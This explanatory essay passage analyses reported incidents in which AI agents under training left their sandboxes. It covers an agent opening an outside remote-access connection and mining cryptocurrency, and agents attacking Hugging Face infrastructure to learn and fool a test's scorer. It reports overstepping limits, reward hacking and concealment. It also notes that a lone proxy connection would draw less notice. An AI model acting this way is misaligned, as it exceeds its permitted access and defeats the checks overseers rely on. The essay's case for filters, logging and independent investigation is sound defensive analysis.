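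The agents worked in sandboxes on a platform that can give each sandbox its own rules for outbound traffic. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team met urgently and at first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured egress filter or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the team could see in the model's logs that the model had started the actions that led to the traffic.

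In the case the developers found most striking, the agent opened a remote-access connection from a cloud machine to an outside address. It also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The developers write that the task instructions didn't include either action and that the tasks didn't require them.

The match between the two sets of records is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, since an outside attacker would have had to strike repeatedly during the same episodes. It is weaker evidence about why the agent acted as it did. The developers don't reproduce the logs, so readers can't check, for instance, whether some of the mining came from malicious code in a package the agent installed. They also don't identify the outside address or explain how the connection got past the egress rules.

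They also give no dates, so nobody can calculate how long the response took. The order of events still shows that the team identified the agent as the cause only after the violations had recurred and the team had compared the firewall's alerts with the training records. Without detailed records of what the agent was doing, the team might have gone on looking for an intruder.

The firewall caught traffic that is unusual for a training server. A single connection to a proxy gateway would have been less conspicuous.

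The developers responded by creating training examples in which an agent faces a similar temptation and chooses a safe course, and they called for more research on the problem. OpenAI likewise plans to reward its models for stopping safely when a task is broken. Such training may make unauthorised access rarer, but an operator still needs the filter and the logs for the remaining cases.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

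Much of the coverage of the Hugging Face attack called the agents "rogue", including the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Some people reasonably object to the word because it suggests software that has turned against its makers, whereas the agents were pursuing a high score on a test their makers had set. Forlini explains the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward.

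OpenAI had also created conditions that encouraged this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. It had sometimes rewarded models during training for exploiting their surroundings. In a test after the incident, using ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

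The word can also shift attention from the company to the software. Willison calls the event an "accidental attack" by OpenAI. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging the company under the main US computer crime law. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988, which would make the people who ran the experiment responsible for what escaped.

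The test was badly designed, but some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway, while others read the same messages and refused. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, so METR disputes the common description of the attack as a theft of answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check that worried them.

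Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the incident implies. It calls the attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. That can be true even if the agents didn't want freedom or have any lasting plan of their own.

"Misaligned" is the more useful word for both incidents because it means only that an agent pursued something its developers didn't intend. The motive matters less to a defender than to the people who train the model, because an egress filter has to stop an agent that wants a better test score as reliably as one with a larger plan.

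### Neither record mentions a residential proxy

Neither incident is a documented case of an agent using a residential proxy without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes several relays that its agents used after leaving the sandbox, all of which were hosted services or machines. In May, agents in a separate training run built a small web proxy, but they hosted it on Hugging Face's platform. The ROME developers' account mentions one outside address and doesn't link it to a residential proxy.

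The OpenAI agents probably had little reason to use a home IP address. Developers' programs routinely connect to Hugging Face from data centres, so a connection from a hosted machine wouldn't have looked unusual. The agents also tried to conceal their actions mainly from the test's scorer, which didn't take into account where their traffic came from.

If nobody has reported an agent secretly using a residential proxy, that is only weak evidence that none has. The website and the proxy seller would have little reason to suspect an agent, and the agent's operator might not recognise the proxy gateway in a log.

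An operator that does notice may not tell anyone. The ROME incident is public because the developers chose to describe it in a paper about something else. OpenAI's involvement became public after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the break-in. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

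Thorough investigations can miss things too. METR's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the relevant activity. A single brief connection to a proxy gateway would be easy to overlook, especially if nobody was looking for it.

The lack of publicly known cases is stronger evidence that none have happened if a case would be likely to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that at least one agent has done this at 50%. Hearing of no cases should lower that estimate to about 47% if a case had a 10% chance of becoming public, and to about 9% if it had a 90% chance. These numbers are invented, but 10% is probably closer to the present situation because a case could stay hidden in so many ways. AI companies could make cases more likely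 to become public by searching their agents' network logs for known proxy gateways and publishing the results, including when they find nothing.
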